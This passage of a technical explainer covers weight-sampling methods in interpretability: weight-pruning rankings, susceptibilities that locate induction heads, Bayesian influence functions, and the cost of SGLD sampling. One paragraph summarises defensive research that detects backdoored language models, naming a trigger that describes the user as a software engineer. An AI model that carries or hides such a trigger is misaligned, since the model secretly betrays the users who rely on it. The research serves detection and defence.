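| Posterior | 21 | 0.67 |
| Long-run SGD | 3 | 3 |
| Workers after 5 local steps | 3.6 | 95 |

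Removing the flat weight raises the total loss by 0.225, while removing the sharp one raises it by 225. The posterior gives the correct ranking. Long-run SGD gives both weights the same standard deviation, so its ranking depends only on their sizes, which are known without variances. The worker gaps reverse the correct ranking. With AdamW, the gaps have nearly equal variance for every weight, so they also rank weights only by size.

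Even with the right variances, one has to remove weights gradually. If a network uses only the sum of two weights, the data don't determine either one individually, and both have low ratios. Either can be removed if the other adjusts to preserve the sum, but removing both loses it.

### Susceptibilities: what a component responds to

Researchers also use copies of the weights to study what each part of a network does. If small changes to one part tend to damage the network's predictions on computer code more than its other predictions, that part is probably involved in handling code. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this effect with a quantity called a susceptibility.

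They sample weights θ near a trained checkpoint θ* from the distribution

p(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/T − (κ/2) ‖θ − θ*‖²),

where T is the temperature and κ sets how strongly the samples stay near the checkpoint. Let φ be the rise in the loss above its value at θ* when only one component's weights change, and let ΔL be the loss on some chosen data minus the loss on ordinary data. The susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

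If a small fraction h of the training data came from the chosen source, the loss would become L + hΔL, which changes the exponent in p by −hΔL/T. The average of φ would then change at the rate −Cov(φ, ΔL)/T per unit of h, and multiplying this rate by T gives the formula for χ. One can therefore predict how the average of φ would respond to new data without training on it.

For a single token (a word or piece of a word), ΔL is the loss on that token minus the average loss. Once each component's average is subtracted, a negative value means that changes which harm the component also make the token harder to predict, so the component helps to predict it. A positive value means the component makes the token harder to predict.

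Baker and colleagues tested this on a language model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They measured the susceptibility of every head to 20,000 tokens from each of their data sets and looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and it separated the starts of words from their ends. The next explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. This circuit continues sequences that the model has already seen, so that after "Prior Art … Prior" the model predicts "Art". Earlier researchers had found the same five heads by switching heads off, and the result held in four separately trained models.

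Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They found 510 clusters with recognizable meanings, such as exponents in algebra and commas in lists of email addresses. Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, a separate technique that breaks a network's internal signals into many rarely active parts.

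### Bayesian influence functions

The same kind of covariance can link two pieces of data. An influence function estimates how a network's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. The classical formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, which is expensive to approximate and often doesn't exist for neural networks. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace it with

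BIF(i, φ) = −Cov(ℓᵢ(θ), φ(θ)),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i and φ is now any quantity of interest, usually the loss on a query. At T = 1/N, the leading term is −g_φᵀ (NA + κI)⁻¹ gᵢ, where g_φ and gᵢ are the gradients of φ and ℓᵢ at the checkpoint. This is the classical formula with a small correction that keeps the inverse finite.

To test their Bayesian method, Kreer and colleagues retrained a small image classifier on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured how well the predicted changes in loss correlated with the real ones. It matched EK-FAC, a leading method based on an approximate Hessian, and did slightly better on small data sets. It took about five times as long as EK-FAC on this network of 2 million weights, but was about 100 times faster on the largest language models they tried, using 2,000 draws, 400 training sequences and 18 queries. On a fine-tuning task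 with Pythia-14M, it predicted the effects of retraining less well than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

### Why these methods do their own sampling

Both methods draw their copies with SGLD, although distributed training produces copies without extra computation. The main reason is that the workers' copies spread in a different shape from the posterior. In the two-direction example, suppose one training example has a gradient of 1 along the sharp direction only, and another has a gradient of 1 along the flat direction only. For a query with a gradient of 1 along both, the posterior makes the flat-direction example 1,000 times as influential as the sharp-direction one. The spread of the workers' copies after five local steps would instead make the sharp-direction example almost 700 times as influential as the flat-direction one.

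Snapshots from long-run SGD would do better but would still lose information. If C = A, they spread equally in all directions, so the covariance of two losses is proportional to the plain dot product of their gradients. Kreer and colleagues included that dot product as a baseline, and it consistently predicted the effects of retraining less well than their own method.

A correlation estimated from eight workers has a standard error of about 0.38, which would hide most real relationships. With 2,000 independent draws, the standard error would fall to about 0.02. SGLD draws are correlated, so their standard error is somewhat higher. Sampling also lets researchers vary one component's weights while holding the rest fixed, and it works at any saved checkpoint, even when the workers' copies no longer exist.

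Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, rely directly on the extra weight that the posterior gives to flat directions. They look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger, and argue that a backdoor must use mostly flat directions or it would harm normal performance. They flag an input if its loss varies independently of the losses on trusted inputs across the sampled model copies. On a language model whose backdoor was triggered by describing the user as a software engineer, their score ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one 98% of the time, compared with 76% for the best method based on internal activations.

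Purpose-made sampling takes far more computation than saving worker gaps. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 to measure every attention head at one checkpoint of a model with 1.4 billion weights. The samples also follow the posterior only roughly. For their 3-million-weight model they set 1/T to 30 and κ to 300, so the variance along a direction with curvature λ is 1/(30λ + 300). Even at a curvature of 10, the variance is half that of a flat direction, whereas the posterior variances in the two-direction example differ by a factor of 1,000. The samples are therefore similar to random noise of equal size in every direction, except along very sharp directions.
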